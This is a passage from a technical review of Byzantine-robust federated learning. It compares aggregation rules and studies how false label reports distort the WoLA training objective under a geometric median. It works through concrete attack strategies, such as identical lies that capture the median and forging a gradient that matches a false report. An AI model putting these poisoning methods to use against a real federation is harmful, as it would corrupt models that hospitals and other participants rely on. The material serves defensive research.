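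Experiments agree with this calculation. Wang and colleagues tested older rules with 20 clients. With bucketing, training failed once there were more than four attackers, but without it, the same rules withstood at least six. Five attackers can spoil half of the ten pairs if each lands in a different pair, which happens in about 52% of random shuffles.

Bucketing takes almost no computation. NNM requires the distance between every two updates, which means 136 distances for 17 clients and almost 500,000 for 1,000 clients. But NNM does not lower the tolerable share of attackers the way bucketing does. If the malicious updates are far from the honest ones, each honest update's n − f nearest neighbours are the honest updates, and mixing replaces each of them with their average. In the same experiments, with half the images sorted, the older rules combined with NNM remained accurate with nine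 attackers out of 20.

NNM fails when attackers are closer to an honest client than other honest clients are. With 30% attackers, several rules combined with NNM broke down once more than 80% of the images were sorted. Wang and colleagues also cite a theoretical guarantee that NNM improves a rule with coefficient κ when the fraction of malicious clients, f/n, is below κ/(8 + 9κ). This bound is always below 1/9, so the guarantee applies only when fewer than about 11% of clients are malicious. The experiments suggest that this condition is too cautious for ordinary attacks.

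STRIKE is a different matter. Liu and colleagues report these accuracies on ImageNet-12:

| Rule | Mimic, without NNM | Mimic, with NNM | STRIKE, without NNM | STRIKE, with NNM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinate-wise median | 59.4% | 66.2% | 43.0% | 39.6% |
| Geometric median | 60.5% | 67.4% | 43.3% | 40.4% |
| DnC | 69.1% | 69.4% | 53.4% | 38.9% |

NNM helped against Mimic but made STRIKE more damaging. A likely reason is that STRIKE builds a cluster of exactly n − f vectors, the number that NNM averages. NNM then averages each vector in the cluster only with the others in it, including the attackers' vectors, which removes what little influence the honest clients outside the cluster had.

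### Three newer rules

Three recent rules treat outlying updates in different ways. The first ignores them completely. Centred clipping shortens distant vectors, but they still pull on the result. Applied repeatedly to the earlier example of 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 100, with a limit τ of 0.5, it settles at 1.175 instead of the honest average of 1.05. The truncated-quadratic rule of Wang and colleagues gives a vector no weight at all if it lies further than τ from the current estimate v:

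v_new = v + (1/n) Σ (g_i − v), summed over clients with ‖g_i − v‖ ≤ τ

For the same five numbers, this converges to 1.05. The server estimates τ from the median and the typical distance to it, so it doesn't need to know the honest average.

The new rule has the same proven coefficient κ that Wang and colleagues prove for centred clipping. For 17 clients, their formula gives 1.3 with two attackers, 6.2 with four and about 1,090 with eight. Because the coefficients are the same, the evidence for preferring truncation comes from experiments, mostly against conspicuous attacks. Under the A Little Is Enough and Mimic attacks, in which attackers send inconspicuous vectors, an older rule based on the Huber loss was slightly more accurate on MNIST. Truncation also cannot protect a client that is the only one with a rare class. In the five-clinic example, it discards the fifth clinic whether it starts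 from the average or the median.

FedLAW, from *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Learnable Aggregation Weights*, learns a weight for each client because filtering can leave the remaining clients with an unbalanced mix of labels, which equal weights do not correct. The server chooses the weights w_i together with the model to minimise Σ w_i L_i, subject to a cap on each weight and on the number of clients with nonzero weight.

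Each update of the model takes two exchanges. The clients first send gradients g_i, from which the server computes a trial model using the current weights. The clients then return their losses L̃_i and new gradients on the trial model. If ḡ is the weighted average of the new gradients, the server computes

h_i = w_i + ab⟨g_i, ḡ⟩ − b L̃_i

where a and b are step sizes for the model and the weights. It keeps the largest values of h_i and adjusts them so that they respect the cap and add up to one. A client gains weight if its gradient points the same way as the others' and if it reports a low loss. The second condition could hurt honest clients with rare classes, since a model that has seen few melanomas will have a high loss at the clinic that holds them.

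BR-DRAG corrects the direction of updates. Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Divergence-Based Adaptive Aggregation for Byzantine Robust Federated Learning*, assume, as FLTrust does, that the server has a small clean dataset and computes its own update r on it in every round. The server rescales each client's update to the length of r and then moves it towards r:

v_i = (1 − λ_i)(‖r‖/‖g_i‖) g_i + λ_i r, with λ_i = c(1 − cos(g_i, r))

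Here cos(g_i, r) is the cosine of the angle between the two updates, and c was 0.5 in the experiments. If r = (1, 0) and an honest client with unusual patients sends (−0.6, 0.8), FLTrust ignores the update because the angle exceeds 90 degrees. BR-DRAG turns it into (0.68, 0.16), which keeps a little of the client's contribution. BR-DRAG would turn (−1, 0), the exact opposite of r, into r.

With c = 0.5, the corrected update has a component along r of at least half the length of r, whatever the client sends. This helps explain why BR-DRAG still converged with 60% malicious clients, but it also means the server's own data largely determines the direction of training. Xiao and colleagues used 3,000 clean images by default. They compared BR-DRAG with Federated Averaging, FLTrust and two versions of the geometric median, but not with a model trained on the clean images alone, so it is hard to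 tell how much the clients added. When they removed three classes from the clean dataset, accuracy fell but stayed above FLTrust's accuracy with all classes. The server also spent 1.4 to 1.5 times as long on each round as an average client with the same hardware.

The main results came from quite different tests:

| Rule | Clients and label skew | Attack | Malicious clients | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
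| Truncated-quadratic | MNIST, 20 clients, 50% sorted | Worst of six | 35% | 91.5%, against 65.0% for the best other rule |
| Truncated-quadratic | CIFAR10, 25 clients, 40% sorted | Worst of six | 16% | 68.2%, against 53.3% |
| FedLAW | CIFAR10, 200 clients, 60% of each class in one group of clients | Label flipping | 40% | 70.5%, against 62.2% |
| FedLAW | CIFAR10, 200 clients, 90% of each class in one group of clients | Reversed gradients | 40% | 59.4%, against 56.2% |
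| BR-DRAG | CIFAR10, 40 clients, α = 0.1 and 0.5 | Sign flipping | 30% | 13.4 and 9.8 points above FLTrust |

These figures do not show which of the three rules is best, because each paper tests only one of them and no paper includes STRIKE, the attack designed for uneven data.

### When the plain average does better

If attackers can change only their labels and the clients' data is very uneven, the server may do best without a robust rule. *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks* gives the example of a spam filter that an organisation trains on its users' mail. A malicious user can mark spam as harmless, but the mail program still computes and sends the gradient correctly.

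The argument compares A, the furthest that a poisoned gradient can lie from the honest average, with ξ, the furthest that an honest one can. If f of n clients are poisoned, the plain average of all gradients differs from the honest average by at most (f/n)A. This bound does not help against a Byzantine client, because A has no limit. When only the labels are wrong, however, A can be bounded. In the model with one score per class, a clinic's gradient is the predicted probabilities minus its label shares. Relabelling changes only the shares, so A cannot exceed √2. The paper proves that A is also bounded for softmax regression, a simple classifier that does use the inputs, and observes the same in neural networks.

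Uneven labels increase ξ. When each honest client holds only one or two classes, honest clients' gradients lie about as far from the average as poisoned ones. Removing outliers with a robust rule then helps little and discards information from honest clients.

The earlier case of 17 clients, with thirteen zeros and four ones, shows how a robust rule can help or hurt. The plain average is 4/17, or 0.24, while a good robust rule returns exactly 0. If the four ones are malicious, the correct value is 0, so the average is off by 0.24 and the robust rule is right. If four of the zeros are malicious instead, the correct value is 4/13, or 0.31, so the average is off by only 0.07 and the robust rule by 0.31.

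The paper proves that, for sufficiently uneven data, the plain average's error has the best possible order whatever fraction of clients is poisoned, although about 10% were poisoned in the experiments. The proof assumes that every client has the same number of examples and that poisoned clients follow the training procedure exactly. A single client that runs altered software breaks the second assumption and can move the average anywhere, so the result is most useful where the operator controls the software but not the labels.

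*Topology-Independent Robustness of the Weighted Mean under Label Poisoning Attacks* (2026) extends the comparison to networks without a server, where each participant averages with its neighbours. When data is highly uneven, a weighted average can beat robust rules there if poisoned participants are rarer in the whole network than in individual neighbourhoods, if the honest participants don't form a connected network, or if their network is sparse and many neighbours are poisoned.

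### Filtering disagreement or removing it

Except for the plain average, the methods above rely on the server to handle differences among honest clients' gradients. WoLA instead has honest clients compute similar gradients.

Suppose the four clinics in the first example each have 2% melanomas instead of none, while the fifth still has 50%. The pooled share is then 11.6%. With the ordinary loss, a server that uses the median trains the model to predict 2%. With WoLA and q set to the pooled shares, each of the four clinics weights its melanomas by 5.8, and the fifth weights them by 0.23. All five then send the same gradient, and the model learns to predict 11.6% under any of the robust rules.

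The server still needs a robust rule, because attackers can ignore the weights. But if it discards an honest update by mistake, it loses little, since the remaining updates carry the same information. STRIKE also loses its advantage when attackers have no skewed group to hide in, and Liu and colleagues suggest that making data less uneven could weaken their attack. These benefits depend on the server having the right q, and in many federations the clients' own label reports are the only accurate source for it.

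## Does the geometric median protect the training objective from false reports?

To limit the effect of false label reports, Erbani and colleagues take the geometric median of the reports instead of their average. The training objective q is the distribution with the smallest total distance to the reports. They chose this rule for two reasons. First, it excludes no reports, whereas the trimmed mean and Krum exclude outliers, which may come from honest clinics with unusual patients. Second, it always returns a probability distribution, whereas the shares in a coordinate-wise median may not add up to one.

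The geometric median of the reported label distributions is also a probability distribution, because each step of Weiszfeld's iteration takes a weighted average of the reports, and a weighted average of distributions is a distribution. In *On the Strategyproofness of the Geometric Median*, El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2021) point out that the coordinate-wise median of (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) is (0, 0, 0), while their geometric median is (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). The plain average is also (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), so the example is no reason to prefer the geometric median to the average.

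The claim about outliers is weaker, because a report that the rule keeps may still have no effect. In the earlier example of five clinics, only the fifth has any melanomas. The geometric median equals the other four clinics' identical reports, so q gives melanomas a share of zero instead of 10%. Under WoLA, the fifth clinic would multiply its loss on every melanoma by zero, so the model would learn nothing about melanomas even though every client reported honestly.

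The earlier bound on how far false reports can shift q doesn't cover this defence either, because Erbani and colleagues prove it only for the average.

### How identical lies take over the median

Every report pulls on the geometric median with the same force, and El-Mhamdi and colleagues describe the median as the point where these forces cancel.

Suppose that f liars all send the same report v. If the server moves its result from v by a small distance t in some direction d, the total distance to the liars grows by ft. The total distance to the honest reports changes by −t⟨A, d⟩, where

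A = Σ (p_i − v)/‖p_i − v‖

is the sum of the unit vectors that point from v towards each honest report p_i. Moving away from v therefore pays only if ⟨A, d⟩ is larger than f. The best direction is that of A itself, for which ⟨A, d⟩ equals the length of A. So v is the geometric median if

‖A‖ ≤ f

El-Mhamdi and colleagues prove the corresponding condition for a single dishonest voter.

With 17 clients and eight liars, the outcome depends on how closely the nine honest clients agree. If their reports are identical, the nine unit vectors are parallel and A has length nine, which is more than eight, so the liars fail. Their eight pulls are also too weak to move the median away from the nine honest reports, so q is exactly right. An average would have given the false report 8/17 (47%) of the weight.

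Suppose that each of the nine honest clients holds a different single class, and that the liars all name a tenth. The unit vector from the lie to each honest report has 1/√2 in that client's class and −1/√2 in the tenth. The sum of these vectors has 1/√2 in nine entries and −9/√2 in the last, so its length is √((9 + 81)/2) = √45, or about 6.7. This is less than eight, the number of liars, so the geometric median is the lie. Every honest example has weight zero, and the honest gradients vanish. An average would have left the nine real classes with 53% of q, in the right proportions.

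The lie can succeed even when honest clients are less specialised than this. The following calculation again uses nine honest clients, eight liars and ten classes, but each honest client spreads part of its data evenly over the other eight honest classes.

| Share of each honest client's largest class | False class in q, geometric median | False class in q, average |
|---|---|---|
| 11% (all reports identical) | 0% | 47% |
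| 20% | 17% | 47% |
| 35% | 47% | 47% |
| 50% | 76% | 47% |
| 63% or more | 100% | 47% |

The geometric median is the better choice when honest reports are similar. It becomes the worse choice when they differ, because the honest reports then pull the median in directions that partly cancel out, while the false reports all pull it in the same direction.

Fewer liars do less damage, but the geometric median still gives them more influence than an average would. If there are 17 clients and every honest client holds a different class, two liars can give a false class 13% of q, four can give it 30% and six can give it 59%. With an average, the figures would be 12%, 24% and 35%. In a very large federation where every honest client holds a different class, liars can give the false class all of q once they make up about 41% of clients.

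Robust rules are most useful when inputs can be arbitrarily large. A false gradient has no size limit, but two label distributions are never more than √2 apart, so even a plain average limits the effect of a false report. The plain average has a similar advantage when attackers can only change their training labels and honest clients' data is very uneven.

Real clinics may differ less than the clients in this worst case. If all six FedISIC clients report truthfully, the geometric median equals the report of the DermLite FOTO client in Vienna, where 6.5% of images show basal cell carcinoma. If the smallest client claims that all its images show basal cell carcinoma, the median's share for that class rises to about 11%. (This calculation treats the last four classes as one.) With an average, the same lie would raise the share from 7% to 24%.

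The defence works well here, but both rules start from a poor estimate because they don't account for how many images each client holds. Basal cell carcinomas make up 14% of the pooled images.

### The rarest class may not be the best lie

Erbani and colleagues tested the geometric median against malicious clients that all report the rarest class. That report moves an average as far as possible, but a different false report can distort a geometric median more.

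Suppose that 15 honest clients train with two liars. Eight honest clients hold only class A and seven hold only class B, so the correct objective is 53% A and 47% B. Even without the liars, the geometric median would wrongly set q to 100% A, because more than half of the reports are 100% A. If the two liars report 100% B, then nine reports are 100% B and eight are 100% A, so q changes to 100% B. The clients with class A would then give all their examples a weight of zero, and the model would learn to predict B for every image.

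If the liars instead report a third class that no client holds, as in the tested attack, q becomes about 87% A, 10% B and 3% the third class. This is slightly closer to the correct objective than the median of the honest reports alone. In this example, q is reversed only when the liars send a report identical to those of seven honest clients.

Few federations split into two such groups, but the example shows that liars can gain by joining an existing minority. Similarly, El-Mhamdi and colleagues find that a voter who wants to manipulate a geometric median should shift their report toward the directions in which the other voters already differ most.

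### What happened in the experiments

Erbani and colleagues simulated 17 clients on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, Purchase100 and CIFAR10, and made two, four, six or eight of them Byzantine. They set the Dirichlet parameter α to 3, 1 or 0.3 for mild, medium or strong label skew. The Byzantine clients attacked the training updates with A Little Is Enough, Fall of Empires, sign flipping, label flipping or Mimic. The server combined the updates with the coordinate-wise median, the trimmed mean, the geometric median or Multi-Krum. Each combination was run with three random seeds, for a total of 2,880 runs per method.

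In WoLA†, the Byzantine clients also sent false label reports before training. The table compares WoLA† with WoLA under true reports, both at α = 0.3. The server added nearest-neighbour mixing (NNM) in both cases, and the last figure in each cell is the accuracy of NNM without WoLA. All figures are averages over the five attacks and the four rules.

| Dataset | 2 Byzantine clients | 4 | 6 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
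| MNIST | 93.7% → 93.7% (93.9%) | 93.4% → 93.3% (91.5%) | 90.0% → 89.8% (67.5%) | 64.6% → 48.7% (35.2%) |
| Fashion-MNIST | 78.5% → 78.3% (79.4%) | 77.4% → 75.0% (74.0%) | 73.9% → 69.3% (54.2%) | 48.8% → 38.9% (30.5%) |
| Purchase100 | 64.0% → 63.7% (69.6%) | 60.6% → 59.3% (58.8%) | 52.6% → 45.7% (28.9%) | 33.0% → 19.5% (15.1%) |
| CIFAR10 | 65.4% → 65.0% (62.7%) | 60.1% → 58.2% (48.7%) | 49.0% → 42.7% (32.5%) | 34.2% → 21.3% (22.5%) |

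Erbani and colleagues average accuracy over all of training, so a model that learns slowly gets a low score even if it ends up accurate. The figures are therefore lower than the finished model's accuracy.

With two Byzantine clients, false reports caused losses of at most 0.4 points at any level of skew, with or without NNM. With four, the largest loss was 2.6 points. With six, the losses reached several points on three of the datasets, but WoLA† with NNM still beat NNM alone by 10 to 22 points under strong skew. A server facing that many attackers would do better to collect the reports, including false ones, than to train without them.

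With eight Byzantine clients, however, false reports lowered the accuracy of WoLA with NNM on CIFAR10 from 34.2% to 21.3%. NNM alone reached 22.5%, so collecting label reports brought no benefit there. On MNIST, WoLA kept some of its advantage. Its accuracy without NNM fell from 54.5% to 47.3%, which was still above the 35.2% of NNM alone and the 38.0% of FoundationFL, the best method that doesn't use label reports. FoundationFL scores each update by its distance from the extremes and adds copies of the one with the highest score.

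On Purchase100 with two Byzantine clients, WoLA performed worse than NNM alone even when all reports were true. This dataset has 100 classes, so under strong skew many clients probably lack some classes, and WoLA cannot align their gradients.

The next table shows how many percentage points of accuracy WoLA with NNM loses because of false reports, averaged over the four datasets. The losses are calculated from the published accuracies.

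| Byzantine clients | Mild skew (α = 3) | Medium skew (α = 1) | Strong skew (α = 0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 1.4 |
| 6 | 1.1 | 2.2 | 4.5 |
| 8 | 3.8 | 10.6 | 13.1 |

The losses grow with both the number of liars and the label skew, as expected from the condition ‖A‖ ≤ f, but this does not prove that the liars controlled the median. More attackers and more skew also make the attacks on the gradients more effective, so the same distortion of q could do more damage. Separating the two effects would require the values of q, but the published tables give only accuracy and gradient dissimilarity.

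Erbani and colleagues also report each method's accuracy under the most damaging of the five attacks for that method. With strong skew and eight Byzantine clients, false reports reduced the accuracy of WoLA with NNM from 24.1% to 14.9% on MNIST and from 18.9% to 11.3% on Fashion-MNIST, where guessing would score about 10%. With six Byzantine clients on MNIST, WoLA with NNM scored 78.9% with true reports and 80.2% with false ones, while NNM alone scored 49.6%.

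Adding NNM did not always help, although Erbani and colleagues write that WoLA† with NNM consistently does better than WoLA† alone. One of the exceptions in their table is MNIST with medium skew and eight Byzantine clients, where WoLA† reached 63.7% under the strongest attack without NNM and 51.4% with it, though the second figure has a standard deviation of 28 points.

Such large deviations make the size of many effects uncertain. The 7.2-point loss on MNIST is much smaller than the 17-point standard deviation of WoLA† in that setting. On Purchase100, with strong skew and six Byzantine clients, false reports raised WoLA's accuracy under the strongest attack from 18.2% to 23.4%, probably by chance. The direction of the effect is clearer, because with eight Byzantine clients, average accuracy fell in all 24 comparisons, which cover four datasets and three levels of skew, each with and without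 NNM.

Erbani and colleagues conclude that false reports continue to have limited influence. The experiments support this for the tested lie when up to four of 17 clients are Byzantine, and to a lesser degree when six are, but not when eight are.

### Would an average have done worse?

The experiments cannot show how much of the protection comes from the geometric median, because Erbani and colleagues did not run WoLA with a plain average of the same false reports, which would have needed no new attack. With two liars, an average would shift at most 12% of the weight in q to the false class, so the loss of accuracy might have been small anyway. With eight liars and strong skew, an average might have done better than the geometric median, as it does in the calculations above.

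Erbani and colleagues do not specify whether, in the runs with true reports, the server computed q from those reports with a geometric median or used the exact label distribution. If it used the exact distribution, the measured loss includes the error that the geometric median introduces even when every client is honest, as with the five clinics.

They tested only one kind of lie, which they chose because it is the worst one for an average. Similarly, El-Mhamdi and colleagues warn that a test of manipulation may find no effective attack either because none exists or because the experimenters missed it. The two-group example shows that better lies against the geometric median exist in at least some federations.

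Overall accuracy can also hide damage to single classes. *BOBA* (Bao and He, 2022) found that robust rules can lose a lot of accuracy on particular classes when labels are skewed. If a class makes up 5% of the test images, a model that never recognises it loses at most five points of overall accuracy. Tolpegin and colleagues' label-flipping attack on the dog class caused this kind of damage. False label reports could have an equally uneven effect, since they raise one class at the expense of all the others.

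The choice of test set matters for the same reason. Erbani and colleagues used one with the same label mix as the honest training data, so a model scores lower if it predicts the rarest class too often. A hospital that cares most about rare diseases might prefer a test set in which all classes count equally. On that test set, giving the rarest class some extra weight could raise the score, so the same attack might look harmless or beneficial.

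In the latest revision of their preprint (September 2025), Erbani and colleagues list as future work a more thorough study of attacks on the training objective and stronger defences against them.

### Clients that exaggerate in their own favour

A client may also lie without wanting to harm anyone. A clinic with many melanoma patients would want the shared model to recognise melanomas well, so it might overstate its melanomas to make q match its own label distribution.

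A rule is called strategyproof if such a client can never do better than tell the truth. El-Mhamdi and colleagues measure how far a rule falls short of this. A rule is α-strategyproof if honesty never leaves the result more than 1 + α times as far from the voter's preferred point as the best lie would. (This α has nothing to do with the Dirichlet parameter.)

A client can pull an average closer to the value it wants by exaggerating its report. In the earlier example, four clinics have 2% melanomas and a fifth has 50%. The fifth can raise the average from 11.6% to 21.6% by claiming that all its images show melanomas. If the other four reports are identical, the geometric median equals them whatever the fifth clinic reports.

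Simple exaggeration also fails when the other reports differ. Suppose the truthful median is 20% melanomas, 40% moles and 40% keratoses, and one clinic's real mix is 40%, 30% and 30%. If the clinic claims 60%, 20% and 20%, or even 100% melanomas, its report is still in the same direction from the median. A report's effect on the median depends only on that direction, so the median does not move.

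A client can gain only by changing the direction of its pull. El-Mhamdi and colleagues give an example with three voters in a plane, one of whom is so far to the right that its pull always points right. Three equal forces cancel only if they are 120 degrees apart, so the second voter's pull also has a fixed direction, and the median must lie on a fixed line through that voter's point. If the third voter is honest, the line from the median to its preferred point meets the fixed line at 60 degrees. By lying, the third voter can move the median along the fixed line to the spot nearest its preferred point, where the angle is 90 degrees. The median is 1/sin 60° ≈ 1.15 times as far from that preferred point when the voter is honest as when it lies this way.

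In other arrangements the gain can be larger, and El-Mhamdi and colleagues prove that it has no upper limit, so no value of α covers every case. But they expect strong incentives to lie to be rare in practice, because the large gains in their proof require the voter's preferred point to be in a very precise position.

El-Mhamdi and colleagues also prove a more reassuring result for large groups. If many voters draw their reports independently from a smooth distribution, then with high probability there is a limit on how much a voter can gain by lying. The limit depends on how evenly the reports vary across directions. If they vary about equally in all directions, a voter can gain almost nothing by lying. If they vary mainly along one direction (a polarised dimension, in their terms), the limit is looser, especially for voters who care most about that dimension.

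Label reports fit these conditions poorly. The theorem needs at least five dimensions. Because shares add up to one, reports on C classes have only C − 1 dimensions, so there must be at least six classes. A smooth distribution also rules out a sizeable group of clients with exactly 0% of some class, and the New York clinic in FedISIC has none of five classes. The theorem describes the limit of many voters, and 17 hospitals may be too few for it to apply. It suggests which federations are at greater risk, but it doesn't guarantee anything for a particular one.

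In FedISIC, the share of ordinary moles ranges from 34% to 94%, which makes it the most polarised dimension of the reports. A clinic that cares strongly about how much weight moles receive would gain the most from a carefully chosen lie. El-Mhamdi and colleagues also describe a possible vicious circle. Dishonest voters move their reports towards the polarised dimension, and this increases the polarisation and gives the next voter a stronger reason to lie. Eventually, the vote would reflect little besides that dimension.

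A simulation of polarisation used 500,000 votes in two dimensions, and dishonest voters with a common goal held 1% of the voting power. These voters gained more from lying as the votes became more stretched along one axis.

As a remedy, El-Mhamdi and colleagues propose rescaling the space to weaken pulls along polarised dimensions, taking the geometric median there, and then reversing the scaling. For label reports, the result would still be a probability distribution because it remains a weighted average of the reports. However, they leave open how to find the right scaling and whether it always exists. If a server estimated the scaling from the reports, lying clients could influence it too.

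The coordinate-wise median gives individual clients less reason to lie. A client that wants the result to be close to its own label shares cannot gain by misreporting alone, although a group can. But the resulting shares may not add up to one, so the server would have to rescale them. A client's claim about one class would then change the shares of the others, and a client acting alone might be able to gain by lying.

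With only two classes, such as benign and malignant, this problem disappears. Each report is a single number, the geometric median is the ordinary median, and neither one client nor a colluding group can gain by lying. The number of reports must be odd, though. If one client reports 40% malignant and another 60%, a server that takes the midpoint gets 50%. The first client can then get the 40% it wants by claiming 20%. Adding a fictitious client with a fixed report prevents this by making the number of reports odd.

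Even a strategyproof rule deters false reports only from clients that want q to be close to their own preferred mix. A Byzantine client that wants to damage the model has no such preference and can send whatever report moves q furthest from the truth.

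## Can the server check the reports, or do without them?

A server can also infer what data a client holds from the client's gradient. In the earlier model with one score per class, a clinic's gradient for the melanoma score is the prediction minus the clinic's share of melanomas, so a server that knows the prediction can subtract the gradient from it to get the share. If the model predicts 33% and a clinic sends −0.17, half of the clinic's images show melanomas.

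Ramakrishna and Dán (2022), in *Inferring Class-Label Distribution in Federated Learning*, extended this to neural networks. The last layer of a classifier usually has one bias per class, a number that it adds to that class's score for every image. With cross-entropy loss, the gradient of this bias is the average predicted probability of the class minus the class's share. The server can't normally calculate the average prediction because it depends on the client's images. But if the server sets all other weights in the last layer to zero before the first round, the model predicts the same probability σ^c for every image, and

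p_i^c = σ^c − (gradient of the bias for class c)

This is exact if the client computes a single gradient on all its data. When Ramakrishna and Dán simulated this case, the squared error was below 10⁻⁹ on all four datasets.

Under Federated Averaging, clients take several training steps and the model's predictions change between steps, so the server can only estimate the shares. Three of the paper's four estimators use labelled examples that the server holds. The server trains the model on one class at a time, records how each class changes the last layer, and finds the mix of classes whose changes add up to the client's update.

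The experiments used ten clients with 100 to 3,000 examples each. The error in the table is the squared Euclidean distance between the true and estimated label distributions. The last column gives the expected error of a server that always guesses an equal share for every label, calculated from the way the experiments drew the clients' label distributions.

| Dataset | Classes | Best estimator, round 1 | Best estimator, round 20 | Guessing equal shares |
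|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census income | 2 | 0.088 | 0.042 | 0.167 |
| MNIST | 10 | 0.052 | 0.135 | 0.082 |
| CIFAR10 | 10 | 0.121 | 0.017 | 0.082 |
| CIFAR100 | 100 | 0.0083 | 0.0040 | 0.0098 |

An error of 0.017 on CIFAR10 means the estimate for each class is typically off by about four percentage points. Ramakrishna and Dán write that the estimates improve as training continues, but on MNIST the estimates got worse, and by round 20 even the best was less accurate than guessing. A server also wouldn't know in advance which estimator to trust.

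### How BOBA finds each client's labels

The server can also use the whole gradient, not just the last layer. Under pure label skew, the whole gradient is approximately Σ_c p_i^c μ^c, as derived earlier. With three classes, all honest gradients therefore lie in or near a triangle whose corners are the class gradients. With C classes, the triangle becomes a (C − 1)-dimensional simplex. BOBA, Bao and He's aggregation rule, estimates a client's label distribution from its gradient's position in this simplex, so the client doesn't need to report it.

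In the example with dogs, flowers and frogs, the corners are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, 0). If a client sends (−1/2, 1/6), its flower share must be 1/6, and its dog share minus its frog share must be −1/2. Since the shares add up to one, the client has 1/6 dogs, 1/6 flowers and 4/6 frogs. A client that sends (0, −1) would need shares of 1, −1 and 1. A share can't be negative, so that gradient must be false.

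Real gradients have far more dimensions, and the server doesn't know the corners. BOBA first looks for the plane (a flat surface of C − 1 dimensions) that contains the simplex. A standard method, truncated singular value decomposition, finds the plane with the smallest total squared distance to a set of vectors, but a single distant vector can tilt that plane. BOBA therefore starts from a plane through class gradients that the server computes itself. It keeps the n − f client gradients closest to this plane, fits a new plane to them, and repeats both steps until the plane stops changing. Then it moves every client's gradient to the nearest point on the plane.

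A malicious client could still send a huge vector that lies within the plane, so the server also needs the corners. It estimates them from a few clean examples of each class, then solves for each client's shares as in the example above. Noise can give an honest client a slightly negative share for a class it lacks, so BOBA rejects a client only if one of its shares falls below a limit, which Bao and He set at −50%. It then averages the remaining gradients.

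The experiments used 100 honest and 15 malicious clients on MNIST and CIFAR10, and 160 honest and 54 malicious clients on AG-News, a collection of news articles on four topics. The server held 20 or 30 clean examples per class. The first two rows show accuracy under the worst of three attacks.

| Method | MNIST | CIFAR10 | AG-News |
|---|---|---|---|
| BOBA | 90.5% | 68.2% | 87.9% |
| Multi-Krum, the best other rule | 89.2% | 54.8% | 77.0% |
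| Server's clean examples only | 82.4% | 23.4% | 81.2% |

BOBA also lost less recall on individual classes than most other rules. On MNIST without attackers, its recall on any class was at most 4.5 points below that of plain averaging. The largest drop was 6.1 points for the geometric median, 20 for Multi-Krum and 75 for the coordinate-wise median. BOBA needed three to five decompositions per round on average, and the time for each is proportional to the number of classes, clients and parameters.

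Clients can still misrepresent their labels when the server doesn't use reports. A malicious client can send the gradient of a client that holds only one class, and BOBA will accept it. Bao and He calculate that this lets a fraction β of malicious clients shift the average label distribution by up to 2β in L1 distance. False reports can shift an averaged q by the same amount with a single message.

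No rule can avoid an error proportional to β in this setting, and BOBA's guarantee is of that order. However, the bound on the damage from malicious clients contains the factor 1 + C·|p_min|, where C is the number of classes and p_min is the lowest negative share allowed. With ten classes and a limit of −50%, this factor is 6. A stricter limit would lower the factor but might exclude more honest clients.

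The guarantee also requires that any n − 2f honest clients have labels varied enough to determine the whole simplex, so n − 2f must be at least C. FedISIC has six clients and eight classes, so the guarantee doesn't apply there even if nobody is malicious. With 17 clients and ten classes, it allows at most three attackers. Each class must also be present at more than f honest clients, which rules out the earlier case of five clinics where only one has melanomas.

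### Estimating labels with simulated clients

*Whispers of Data* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2025) estimates a client's label shares from its accuracy on each class instead of from its gradient. A model is usually more accurate on new examples of a class if it has trained on many examples of that class. The server first estimates the size of the client's dataset by varying how much data a simulated client trains on until its gradients are about as long as the real client's. It then simulates many clients of that size with different label distributions, records how their accuracy on each class changes over the rounds, and trains a neural network to predict the label shares from these records. Finally, the server measures the real client's accuracy in the same way and feeds the results to the network.

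The next table gives the L1 distance between the true and estimated label distributions at the strongest label skew tested. It includes a method by Dai and colleagues that, like Ramakrishna and Dán's, uses the last layer. FER2013 is a dataset of facial expression photographs.

| Method | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | FER2013 | AG-News |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
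| Dai and colleagues | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.41 | 0.15 |
| Ramakrishna and Dán | 0.53 | 0.31 | 0.55 | 0.53 |

A distance of 0.08 means the estimate assigns 4% of the client's data to the wrong classes. When the labels were nearly even, Dai and colleagues' method was slightly more accurate on MNIST and AG-News. When clients added strong noise to protect their privacy, the error of Ma and colleagues' method rose to 0.26, but the noise also reduced the shared model's accuracy to about 50%.

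This method needs a lot of data. The simulated clients held 3,000 to 5,000 examples each, and the server has to draw these from its own labelled data. The server also has to observe a client for many rounds, whereas WoLA needs q before training starts.

### Would a comparison expose a liar?

The server could ask every client for an ordinary gradient before it sets q, use the gradient to estimate the client's label distribution, and reject any report that differs from the estimate by more than 0.3 in L1 distance. A client with 5% of its data in a class that claims to have 100% is off by 1.9, far more than the estimation errors Ma and colleagues reported, so the server would catch it if its gradient were honest. Smaller lies would pass, but four liars among 17 could shift an averaged q by at most 4/17 × 0.3, or about 0.07, from what their true reports would have given. Without the check, they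 could shift it by 0.46, as calculated earlier.

These figures come from calculations. Bao and He, Ramakrishna and Dán, and Ma and colleagues infer label distributions but do not compare them with the reported ones, and Erbani and colleagues did not include such a check in their experiments.

The main weakness is that a lying client can make its gradient fit its report. This is trivial if the server looks only at the biases of the last layer. Without any data, the client can subtract the label shares it reported from the predicted probabilities and send the result.

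A check on the whole gradient is harder to fool, because a client that claims to hold only dogs must send something close to the dog gradient. It could compute this from a few dog pictures, or from artificial ones like those that Mei and colleagues' attacker generates. The attacker that Erbani and colleagues assume wouldn't even need pictures, because it knows the honest clients' gradients and reports. In the example with three honest clients, whose ordinary gradients are g_1 = (1/3, 1/3), g_2 = (0, 1/3) and g_3 = (−1/2, 1/6), the attacker can use their shares to calculate

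6g_1 − 7g_2 + 2g_3 = (1, 0)

This is exactly the dog gradient. The attacker can repeat the calculation for any class if the honest clients' label distributions vary enough.

An attacker could also collect nothing but images of the rare class. Its report would then be true, and no comparison could fault it, although it would still pull q towards that class. (Cryptographic validity checks have a similar limit, because they can show that a report has the right form but not that the data behind it is representative.)

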